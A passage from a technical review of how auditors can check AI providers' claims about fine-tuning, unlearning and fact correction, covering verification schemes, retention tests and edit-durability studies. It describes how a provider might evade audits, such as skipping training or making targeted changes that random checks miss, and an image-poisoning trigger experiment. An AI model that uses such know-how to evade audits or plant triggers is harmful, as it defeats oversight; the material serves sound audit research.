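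A provider that found the altered copies could train on those alone. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find them, it succeeded in only one of eleven trials, on a set of 100 examples of which ten were altered. Much stronger models are now available, so this is weak reassurance. Searching for repeated phrases was unreliable on most datasets, but on the recipes and a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, a search for the most common ten-word phrases found at least part of the signature within the first 0.5% of the examples. The provider would have to guess that ten words was the right length.

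Even an honest pass leaves much open. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vTune cannot show whether the provider trained for the promised number of iterations, or adjusted all the weights rather than a cheaper add-on. (Auditors can also use triggers to check deletion, which raises different problems.)

### Rechecking parts of the training

Later work uses evidence from the training process itself. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that vTune catches only providers that skip fine-tuning entirely. In their system, AFTune, the provider divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The customer later picks some blocks at random. Secure hardware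 at the provider's site reruns those blocks and compares the results with the saved numbers, so the customer never sees the weights.

The provider has to commit to its records before it learns which blocks the customer will check. If it has cheated in k of N blocks and the customer checks s of them, the chance of catching it is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking ten gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one block is false, the chance falls to 1%. Checking a few blocks will therefore usually catch a provider that skips much of the training, but probably not one that makes a single targeted change. The record-keeping slowed the training of two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, by 11% to 36%, and required about 130 to 300 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

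In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the auditor reads the provider's reports of how much the loss and the weights changed at each training step, and checks a larger share of the steps with unusual values. The provider could have invented these values, so the auditor uses them only to choose which steps to repeat from a saved copy of the model.

How well this works depends on the type of cheating. In 200-step training runs on a model with 7 billion weights, 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) looked unusual, but only 1 of 15 skipped steps did. Compared with purely random checks that had the same chance of picking a false step, the method reduced the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When none of the skipped steps looked unusual, the method took 38% longer. The researchers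 chose the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor would not have.

ReplayAudit requires the auditor to see the model's saved states and the training examples. This suits a customer who supplied the data, but not an outside auditor who isn't allowed to see sensitive records. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic proofs that reveal none of the private data. These proofs take so much computation that, according to Jin and colleagues, VeriLoRA works only for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model.

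None of these methods shows that the model improved, since a provider can carry out every step correctly on data that teaches the model nothing useful. The customer still needs the held-out questions to check for improvement. A passing score on the declared task also does not rule out other changes. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found that standard questions can miss undeclared changes from fine-tuning.

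### Three rings of knowledge to keep

When a neural network trains on new material, it can lose things it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Hubble models, for example, lost passages seen early in training. The most detailed recent measurements of this loss come from unlearning rather than ordinary fine-tuning. Most approximate unlearning methods are a kind of further training, so the same tests work for both, but the amounts lost may differ.

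Nobody can list everything a model knows, so the auditor samples it in three rings, at increasing distance from the change.

| Ring | After a model unlearns one invented author | After a model learns a new returns period for shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set | Questions about the other invented authors | Questions about company facts from earlier fine-tuning |
| Close facts | Questions about real authors of similar books | Questions about the returns period for bags |
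| General ability | World facts, arithmetic, following instructions | World facts, arithmetic, following instructions |

The rings can overlap. The other invented authors are in the retain set but are also very similar to the author the model should forget. The auditor also has to make sure that a model could answer the questions about close facts without the forgotten information. If the answer to a question about one author depends on knowing who her forgotten teacher was, a wrong answer may mean that the unlearning worked. With stand-in data, the auditor can check this on a reference model. Questions that the reference model cannot answer do not test retention.

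Testing only the questions that the original model answered correctly can make an unchanged model appear to have lost knowledge. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and chooses at random on the other 40. It gets about 70 right, ten of them by luck. The auditor keeps these 70, reshuffles the options and asks again. The unchanged model still answers the 60 correctly but gets only two or three of the other ten right, so its score falls from 100% to about 89%. The auditor can avoid this error by selecting the questions in a first round and comparing both models in a second.

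### How Model Utility combines nine scores

Maini and colleagues summarise retention in a single number called Model Utility. They test three groups of questions (the retained invented authors, real authors and world facts) and score each group in three ways:

- Probability measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer. For the invented authors it is adjusted for the length of the answer. For the other two groups it is the correct answer's share of the total probability of all the answer options.
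- ROUGE-L recall measures the overlap between the correct answer and the one the model actually writes.
- The truth-ratio score measures whether the model favours the correct answer over similar wrong ones.

The truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer, again adjusted for length. The correct answer is reworded because training may have made the original wording unusually likely. If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.1 and the correct one has 0.5, the ratio R is 0.2. The score is max(0, 1 − R), which is 0.8 here and 0 when the wrong answers are, on average, at least as likely as the correct one.

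The three scores can disagree. If a model starts to write nonsense but still assigns the correct sentence a high probability, only ROUGE-L falls. ROUGE-L stays high when the correct answer becomes less probable but is still the model's most probable answer. In the historical novelist example, a wrong answer scored 0.8 on ROUGE-L, but the truth ratio would show that the model assigned "Romance" a higher probability than the correct answer.

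Model Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores:

Model Utility = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

If eight scores are 0.6 and one is 0.1, the eight add 8/0.6, or about 13.3, to the sum of reciprocals, and the low score adds 10. Model Utility, the harmonic mean, is then 9/23.3, or about 0.39, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.54. A provider therefore can't easily offset a collapse in one area with good results in the others.

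Model Utility is much less sensitive to moderate damage. If all nine scores are 0.6 and one falls to 0.4, the model has lost a third of its score in that area, but Model Utility drops only from 0.60 to 0.57. It also cannot show where the damage is, since nine scores of 0.39 would give the same result as the mixture above. An auditor should ask for all nine scores, before and after the change.

### How much do models lose?

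Maini and colleagues tested four simple unlearning methods, and all of them lowered Model Utility. In one run, they used gradient difference to unlearn ten of the 200 invented authors from Llama 2. This method trains the model to do worse on the forget set while continuing to train it on the retain set. Answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and answers about world facts hardly changed.

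Peleg and colleagues measured the effect of distance in more detail. They made models forget real events, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and wrote questions at 16 levels of closeness to what was forgotten. The closest level covers other facts about the same thing, such as the year of Challenger's first flight. More distant levels cover other shuttles, then other accidents and space missions. The table shows the percentage of questions that a small Llama 3.2 model, with 3 billion weights, answered correctly before and after unlearning. The unlearning methods used the training data from an older benchmark.

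| Model | General knowledge | Distant topics (levels 6–15) | Related topics (levels 1–5) | Closest facts (level 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86 | 48 | 36 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 64 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| NPO | 85 | 38 | 21 | 16 |
| RMU | 84 | 45 | 38 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 43 | 32 | 0 |

NPO treats the unwanted answers as examples of bad output, RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic, and JensUn++, the researchers' own method, teaches the model to decline the question. These three methods left general knowledge almost intact, but all four methods destroyed most or all of the closest facts. If a provider had declared that the model forgot only the disaster, the general-knowledge score would have seemed to confirm it.

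Retention scores also have to be read alongside forgetting scores, because a method that leaves the model unchanged retains all its knowledge. RMU retained knowledge of related topics well, but the model still output all the target facts when the question was reversed.

The same experiments show why retention tests also need new questions. Unlearning with NPO taught the model the answers to the retained questions used in the process, raising its score on them from 28% to 77%. But it also damaged the model's knowledge of related topics, and its score on new questions about them fell from 36% to 21%.

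Knowledge can also resemble the target only in wording. Peleg and colleagues asked how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, which resembles a question about how many seconds the shuttle Challenger flew. They also asked for the depth of Challenger Deep, a place on the ocean floor that shares only its name with the shuttle. Most unlearning methods lowered scores on both types of question. So if a customer named Baker asks for deletion, an auditor has reason to test questions about bakers.

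The loss depends on the training data as well as the method. When Peleg and colleagues included close facts and similar wordings among the examples to keep, gradient difference did far less damage. The average over all retained questions was 45%, compared with 24% on the older data and 51% before unlearning. NPO did not improve (40%, compared with 41%). An auditor should ask which examples the provider used to protect the model's other knowledge, and write test questions about topics those examples don't cover.

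### Questions that mix kept and forgotten facts

Standard tests put questions about forgotten and retained facts in separate prompts, but real users may ask about both at once. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined two questions about TOFU's invented authors in one prompt. The first asked for the name of an author born in Kazakhstan, whom the model should have forgotten, and the second for one born in Ghana, whom it should still know. A reference model that had not been trained on the first author got the first name wrong and the second right, as a model should after successful unlearning.

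The unlearned models did not manage this. One that had learned to decline questions about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten material, but it classified the whole prompt as a retained question, and the model named both authors. Both methods had given usable answers to retained questions asked alone. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, was hardly affected by the mixing, though it had already damaged the retained answers more.

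Thaker and colleagues also changed questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. They replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the dangerous biology material that a model had unlearned with RMU. This should make no difference, or even make the question easier, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. The unlearned model's accuracy fell by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing.

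In *BLUR*, a follow-up by the same group, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended both tests. When they inserted terms from a longer list instead of one fixed term, RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, while the scores of other methods barely moved or rose. This weakness therefore seems specific to RMU. The mixed prompts appeared to hurt every method. On questions about Harry Potter and about celebrities, adding a forgotten question typically reduced the overlap between the unlearned and original models' answers to the retained question by a factor of two to three.

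Part of that fall may not come from unlearning, because any model may write a different or shorter answer when given two questions. Hu and colleagues did not report how the original model scored on the mixed prompts. *RA²* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that protects knowledge close to the forget set, reports this score for the benchmark on dangerous knowledge. The scores are ROUGE-L recall, measured against the original model's answer to the retained question alone, so the original model scores 1 by definition when asked only that question.

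| Model | Retained question alone | Mixed prompt | Mixed prompt, as a share of the original model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.238 | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.056 | 24% |
| Gradient difference | 0.33 | 0.021 | 9% |
| RMU | 0.56 | 0.129 | 54% |
| RA² | 0.57 | 0.167 | 70% |

The original model, which had unlearned nothing, scored about four times lower on the mixed prompts. Gradient ascent and RMU also fell by a factor of about four, so there is little sign that the forgotten question did them any extra harm. Gradient difference fell by a factor of 16, which suggests a real problem. RA² kept the most of the original model's score. The comparison is rough because the original model's score of 1 comes from comparing its answer with itself. Still, an auditor who looked only at the unlearned models would have blamed unlearning for a drop that occurs without it.

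Thaker and colleagues' example does not have this weakness, because their reference model handled the same prompt correctly. An auditor without a reference model can pair each retained question with another retained question as a simple control. If the model answers these pairs well but fails when a retained question is paired with one about forgotten material, mixing the two kinds of question causes the failure.

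Two questions in a row are also the easiest mixture to write, but Hu and colleagues point out that some single questions involve both what the model should forget and what it should keep. A model that has unlearned how to make biological weapons may have to answer whether Botox, which contains botulinum toxin, is a suitable treatment for migraines. Before using such questions, the auditor needs the provider to say which answer counts as correct, because a refusal could satisfy the claim about forgetting while contradicting the claim about retention.

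## Do corrections last?

A correction replaces one of a model's answers with another. The provider may fine-tune the model on the new fact, try to undo the effect of the data from which the model learned the wrong answer, or use knowledge editing, which calculates a small change to the weights that should alter one fact and nothing else. With any of these methods, the provider is declaring that the model gives the right answer now and will still give it after the next update.

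### Scoring a correction

Researchers usually split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In "Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain", the football club is the object, and an edit might replace it with Inter Miami. Three measures are standard:

- Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the edited question.
- Paraphrase success is the same share for rewordings of the question.
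- Neighbourhood success is the share of similar questions, such as which club another footballer plays for, that the model still answers correctly. General retention scores are too coarse to catch damage this close to the edit.

These scores depend on what counts as giving an answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for each of the two most common datasets. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's most probable answer. On CounterFact, which replaces true facts with false ones, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit replaces "Paris Saint-Germain" with "Inter Miami", and the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 3%, the old one 2% and "Barcelona" 60%. The edit passes under the CounterFact rule, although a user will probably read "Barcelona".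 A declared success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider states which rule it used.

### What should follow from the new fact?

If Messi has moved to Inter Miami, other answers have to change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, list six kinds of question that test this. Four of them apply to Messi's move:

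| What the question tests | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Which club does Leo Messi play for? | Inter Miami |
| A fact about the new answer | In which country does Messi's club play its home games? | United States |
| Another way to refer to the subject | Which club does the captain of Argentina's 2022 World Cup team play for? | Inter Miami |
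| A different fact about the subject | What is Messi's place of birth? | Rosario, as before |

The other two concern logical rules and facts with several right answers. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Prince must also become that person's sibling, and his sister Tyka Nelson must remain one of his siblings.

The benchmark contains several thousand edits, with roughly 20 to 25 questions each. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that worked on the edited question itself, and only questions the model could answer before the edit. A wrong answer therefore suggests that the change didn't spread, rather than that the model lacked the related facts to begin with. They tested three editing methods. ROME changes the weights of one layer of the model, MEMIT extends this to many facts and several layers, and MEND trains a second network to produce the changes. Average accuracy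 was between 38% and 66%. The models nearly always answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, but were much less accurate on logical consequences of the edit. ROME's accuracy on these consequences, with the model GPT-J, was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

Edits to popular subjects probably do worse because the model has learned more facts that depend on the edited one. An invented person used as stand-in data is an easy case because the model has learned only, say, five facts about them. A provider that tested its editing method only on such people would overestimate how well it works on a well-known product.

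Newer methods have the same weakness. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to popular subjects, including edits made with AlphaEdit, which tries to change the weights only in directions that don't disturb existing knowledge. AlphaEdit scored 100% on other names for the subject but 21% on logical consequences. The paper's proposed method scored 26%.

When a correction fails, the model often gives something other than the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on the model LLaMA. The model gave the old answer in about a fifth of them, wrote something like "unknown" in 45%, and gave another wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. An auditor who searched the replies only for the old answer, such as "Paris Saint-Germain", would miss most of the failures.

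The experiments also suggest a useful control, which is to put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights. Cohen and colleagues did this by introducing the fact with "Imagine that", and on LLaMA it beat ROME by 29 points on average. If a model answers a question correctly with the new fact in its prompt but not after the edit, it can do the reasoning, so the edit caused the failure.

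### Corrections that later training undoes

A provider that has corrected a model will usually go on training it. Cheng and colleagues measure the effect with the Edit Flip Ratio:

Edit Flip Ratio = edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it / all edits that worked before fine-tuning

Suppose a provider makes 1,000 corrections and 900 of them work. After fine-tuning, 200 of the 900 fail, but 50 of the 100 that had failed now work. The flip ratio is 200/900, or about 22%. The success rate falls only from 90% to 75%, because the 50 new successes offset some of the losses.

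In one such late success from the study, an edit was meant to make the model give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning on unrelated data, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suspect that other edits in the same batch had interfered with this one and that fine-tuning removed those other edits.

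The study covers 254 configurations. Cheng and colleagues made between 100 and 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned the models on reasoning questions unrelated to the edits. They adjusted either all the weights or a small add-on (LoRA, or a variant called DoRA). The table gives the percentage of 1,000 zsRE edits that were successful.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
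|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

The largest fall that Cheng and colleagues highlight is from 93.23% to 50.45%, for Llama 2 after LoRA. The table leaves out MEMIT on Llama 2 because the study prints identical figures for it on both datasets, which looks like a copying error. The study's summary of relative losses also seems to have the LoRA and DoRA columns swapped, so it can't show which is safer for corrections.

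Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits in GPT-J but destroyed most of those in Llama 2. So even if corrections to one model survive a kind of training, a provider can't assume that corrections to another model will.

The best-known figure from the study is a flip ratio of 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J on zsRE followed by LoRA. It doesn't fit the success rates for the same run, which fell from 89.81% to 49.97%. That fall means at least 44% of the successful edits (39.84/89.81) later failed, and more if any failed edits started to work. For DoRA, the study reports a flip ratio of zero although success fell by 66 points. The two measures may treat partly correct answers differently, but the published definitions don't explain the gap. An auditor can avoid the problem by asking for the result of every edit before and after fine-tuning and calculating both figures from those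 results.

The rule for counting an edit as successful also makes a large difference. When GPT-J was given 10,000 MEMIT edits and then fine-tuned with LoRA, edit success fell by 30 points on zsRE but by less than 5 on CounterFact, where the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. The datasets differ in other ways too, but Cheng and colleagues think the looser rule is the likely reason.

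All of these models are old and small by today's standards, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to a current commercial model. They do show that a correction can work perfectly right after the edit and then disappear when the model is trained on an unrelated subject.

### Are edited facts more fragile than other facts?

Fine-tuning can damage any of a model's knowledge, so an auditor needs to know whether it damages corrections more than other knowledge. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that the model had learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned the edited models on web text, factual statements, film reviews, or instructions with answers. Before fine-tuning, they removed any training text that shared key words with the facts, so that it could not contradict or reinforce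 them.

In GPT-2 XL, editing alone reduced the share of pretraining facts the model got right from 100% to about 80%. Fine-tuning then left that share almost unchanged, but the model generally lost more of the edited facts. The size of that loss depended on the editing method and the fine-tuning data. Facts edited with ROME survived best when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the edits, and survived poorly otherwise. Results were similar for a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

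The model's confidence just after an edit did not predict whether the fact would last. On average, it gave the edited answers a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the pretraining facts. In one example, Wen and Zhang changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and the probability of "Apple" rose to 99.2%. After two passes of training on unrelated web text, neither Apple nor Microsoft was among the three most probable answers, which were Intel, Nokia and Google.

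Real corrections could last longer than these false edits, because they are normally true and later training data may support them. Fifty facts are also a small sample. But the comparison is easy to repeat in an audit. If accuracy falls on both the corrected facts and a control group of old facts, the new training has done general damage. If it falls only on the corrected facts, the weakness is in the provider's editing method.

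Freezing the edited layers during later training may protect the edits. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48, the model retained edited facts about as well as pretraining facts. Cheng and colleagues found instead that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all layers. But the all-layer success rate they use for comparison is 90.55%, while their main results give 49% to 57% for the same model, edits and dataset. The evidence for freezing is stronger, though it comes from single edits, and neither study removes the need to retest.

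Further corrections can also undo earlier ones. According to *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), Llama 2 gradually lost earlier edits as researchers made new ones, and by 100 edits the editing method MEMIT performed very poorly. A provider that corrects its model every week therefore has to retest its earlier corrections each time.

### The model may still accept the old answer

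All the tests so far have the model produce an answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, also had models judge answers. They invented 150 facts, such as a medicine that cures a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on several wordings of each fact. They then replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training.

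The models switched to the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one, but when asked yes-or-no questions, they often confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that no training sentence had stated that the old answer was wrong, and that real updates rarely do either.

Suppose the shop used to allow 60 days for returning shoes and now allows 45. The corrected model answers "45 days" to an open question. A customer then writes, "I have 60 days to return these, right?", and the model agrees. If the fact concerns a person, the same failure could matter for the legal duty to keep personal data accurate. To detect it, the auditor needs four questions:

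- How long is the returns period for shoes? (45 days)
- Is the returns period for shoes 45 days? (yes)
- Is the returns period for shoes 60 days? (no)
- Is the returns period for shoes 20 days? (no)

The 20-day question shows whether the model agrees with whatever the user suggests. If the model rejects 20 days but accepts 60, the old fact still affects its answers. Suppose a model gives the new answer for 95 of 100 corrected facts but rejects the old answer for only 40. Measuring only how often the model gives the new answer would show 95% success, although at most 40 of the corrections are complete.

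When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the learned answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them fell more slowly. A single combined score would not show this difference, so the auditor should report a separate score for each ability.

The evidence from large commercial models is weaker. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a certain place in the American music charts in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting songs that had held that place in a neighbouring week than at rejecting random songs from the top ten. They may have retained outdated facts, or they may have confused the dates. Gemini 3 Flash made the error about equally often with songs from earlier and later weeks, which fits confusion about dates better than the survival of an old answer.

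### Correcting a model by removing bad data

A provider may know that some training data was wrong without having the right answers to replace it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They assume the provider has found only some of the bad data and wants to remove the effect of all of it. Their main measure is corrected accuracy, the share of new examples of the affected kind that the model classifies correctly.

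In one experiment, researchers added a small white pattern to 500 of the 50,000 training images in a standard collection and gave those images the same wrong label. The model learned to give that label to any picture with the pattern. When fewer than 400 of the 500 images were identified, even removing them and retraining from scratch didn't help, because the model learned the same error again from the altered images that remained.

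The usual reference for privacy claims, a model retrained without the forget set, is therefore the wrong standard for corrective claims, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes. The auditor has to measure accuracy against the correct labels instead, which requires no sensitive data. The auditor can add the pattern to fresh public images and check how the model labels them.

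A method that corrects one type of error can fail on another. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, removed the effect of the white pattern when the provider had found only 10% of the altered images. It also lowered accuracy on other images by about nine points. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, the same method didn't help. These experiments used image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about how much bad text a provider would have to find.

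Sometimes the provider no longer has the training data. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, use a small substitute set with the same type of error. They briefly fine-tune the faulty model on it, which makes the error worse, and then move the weights in the opposite direction:

corrected weights = faulty weights − c × (weights after the extra training − faulty weights)

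The number c sets the size of the correction. The result depends on how well the substitute set represents the real error, so the auditor should test with faulty examples that the provider did not include in that set.

### Does the earlier answer come back?

*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether removing false information from a language model brings back what it knew before. The test uses 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. The original Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, answered about 66% of the questions about these facts correctly. Training it on passages that mixed false facts about these people with true facts about other subjects reduced this to about 46%. The researchers then tried to make the model unlearn the passages without showing it any correct answers.

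The table covers the questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted model got wrong. The figures are percentages.

| Unlearning method | Right answer returned | Different wrong answer | False answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4 | 20.2 | 6.4 |
| KL divergence | 39.2 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3 | 66.3 | 12.4 |

KL divergence pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those it made before unlearning. NPO restored the right answer more than three times as often as gradient ascent. Gradient ascent also damaged about a third of the answers that the corrupted model had still got right, so overall accuracy fell to 35%, whereas it rose to 63% with NPO. An auditor who checked only whether the false answer had gone would rate the three methods almost equally, with scores between 88% and 94%.

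With KL divergence, accuracy also depended on what the provider put into the forget set. It was 58% when the set contained only the false facts and 42% when it also contained the true facts around them. NPO did well with either set. The model was also more likely to recover the kinds of facts it had usually gotten right before, such as a person's citizenship, than a cause of death or a list of awards.

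These results may be optimistic, because the corruption and the unlearning applied the same type of LoRA add-on to the same parts of the model. Errors from pretraining could be harder to reverse. In a tougher test, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in encyclopedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, for example turning every "John" into "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67% to 31%, and no method raised it above 33%.

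An auditor can run the same kind of test on a copy of the provider's model. The auditor records the copy's answers to public questions, trains it to give some false answers, uses the provider's procedure to remove them, and asks the questions again. The recorded answers serve as the reference, so nobody needs to retrain the model from scratch.

### When to test

Providers often compress a model before releasing it, by storing each weight with fewer bits or setting some weights to zero. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects edits to Llama 3. It compared two methods, AWQ and GPTQ, that reduce each weight from 16 bits to 4. The success score for edits made with LoRA depended on the method and on whether editing or compression came first. With AWQ, it was about 1.0 (the maximum) in the better order and 0.92 in the worse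 order. With GPTQ, it was 0.58 and 0.21. In the better order, accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 59% with AWQ and 58% with GPTQ, so a provider that checked only MMLU after compressing with GPTQ wouldn't have noticed that many of its corrections were lost.

A reasonable schedule tests corrections at three points:

| When | What to test | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the correction | The corrected question, rewordings, consequences, neighbouring facts, and yes-or-no questions about the old and new answers | The model before the correction |
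| After each later update, including further corrections and unlearning | The same questions for all earlier corrections, and a control group of uncorrected facts | The results right after each correction |
| After compression | The same questions, put to the compressed model that users will receive | The uncompressed model and the results right after each correction |

The later tests need new wordings as well as the original ones. Unlearned information that returns after further training requires separate tests.

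The comparison with the first results matters because small losses add up. Suppose each update undoes 5% of the corrections that still work. Every update looks almost harmless when compared only with the previous version, but after ten updates about 40% of the original corrections no longer work.

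## Does the model behave as if it had never seen the data?

When a provider removes data, the auditor has no single right answer to check for, as there would be if the provider had corrected a fact. A model that never trained on a customer's records would still answer some questions about her correctly by guessing, so the auditor has to find out what such a model would do and compare the provider's model with it.

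### Why a low score proves little

The simplest test is to ask the model about the forget set and count the correct answers, but a model that has forgotten the data should not score zero. Llama 2 had a word-overlap score of 0.36 before it had seen TOFU's invented authors, and Maini and colleagues measured 0.44 for the smaller model Phi-1.5. The expected score can be much higher for images. In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 without a tenth of the training pictures. The classifiers still labelled 93% of the missing pictures correctly, because they had learned from similar ones. An unlearned classifier that got only half of those pictures right would clearly differ from a model that never saw them.

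A model can also score low while still holding the information. One unlearning method in Maini and colleagues' tests trains the model to reply with one of about 100 versions of "I do not know the answer". Word overlap with the original answer then falls whether or not the facts are still in the weights. Another method damaged a model so badly that its answer about an invented author's plans ended in "running running running". A model that had never been trained on data about that author would normally make up a plausible answer. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) warns that accuracy and similar scores, measured in small experiments, can create a false sense of security, and it also compares the models' internal representations of the data.

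The auditor therefore needs a reference model. With TOFU, the auditor can get one by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the 180 authors outside the forget set, instead of all 200, which takes little compute. The auditor also needs a measure of how much the unlearned model and the reference model differ on the forget set.

### The Truth Ratio

For this, Maini and colleagues use the Truth Ratio, which also enters into Model Utility. Written out for a single question, it is:

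R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(reworded correct answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and length is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in that answer. The exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.001, but the adjusted figure is 0.5.

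GPT-4 wrote five wrong answers to each question, using the same sentence pattern as the reworded correct answer. R is the average adjusted probability of the wrong answers divided by that of the correct one. Suppose the wrong answers have adjusted probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which average 0.14. If the correct answer has 0.12, R is about 1.17, so the model gives the wrong answers a slightly higher probability on average. After training on the author, the model might give the correct answer 0.7, and R would fall to 0.2 if the wrong answers still averaged 0.14.

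A model that never trained on the author will have a low R on some questions in the forget set, perhaps because the author's name hints at her birthplace. The unlearned model should have a low R on those questions too, so a higher R on the forget set is not always better, and neither is a higher loss.

Published versions of the formula differ. *Replay What Matters* (2026) replaces the ordinary average in the numerator with the geometric mean, which for five answers is the fifth root of the product of their probabilities. In the example, that mean is 0.10, so R is 0.83 instead of 1.17, and the same model appears to prefer the correct answer. An auditor has to use the same formula for both models and ask which formula the provider used.

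Maini and colleagues chose the Truth Ratio over simpler measures for two reasons. First, two reference models trained with different random seeds can assign quite different probabilities to the same answer, although neither has seen data about the authors to be forgotten. Second, two answers can have the same low word overlap with the correct answer but nothing in common with each other.

### From Truth Ratios to Forget Quality

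Each model now has one Truth Ratio per question. Forget Quality compares the two collections with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test:

1. For any value x, find the share of questions on which the unlearned model has a Truth Ratio of x or less. Do the same for the reference model.
2. Find the value of x at which these two shares differ most. The difference there is the gap, D.
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as D if both collections were independent samples from one distribution.

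The p-value is called the Forget Quality. Researchers normally hope for a low p-value, which lets them claim a difference, but here the provider hopes for a high one. Some papers report its base-10 logarithm, so 0.05 becomes about −1.3. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still uses the p-value to measure forgetting.

Maini and colleagues rejected the t-test and the Wilcoxon test because they compare only averages or medians. Suppose the reference model has a Truth Ratio close to 1 on every question, while the unlearned model has 0.2 on half the questions and 1.8 on the rest. The averages match, but the unlearned model still clearly favours the truth on half the questions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would detect this difference.

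They also tested whether the measure detects differences in training data. Llama 2 and Phi-1.5, each trained on the same 180 authors, had similar Truth Ratios on questions about those authors (p = 0.90). The Truth Ratios of a Llama 2 model trained on all 200 authors and one trained on only 180 differed on questions about the other 20 (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹).

None of the four unlearning methods tested did well. When the forget set covered two authors, no method reached a p-value of 0.05, even after ten passes through it. With larger forget sets, some models reached high p-values, but they had lost so much other knowledge that they were unusable.

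### A high p-value does not show that the models match

A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference, and a small test finds few differences. For n questions per model, the 5% test rejects only if the observed gap exceeds about

1.36 × √(2/n)

The table applies this to TOFU's three forget sets. The last column shows how the p-value changes with the number of questions when the observed gap stays at 0.15.

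| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest observed gap that passes | p-value for a gap of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | about 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 200 | about 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 400 | about 0.10 | 0.0002 |

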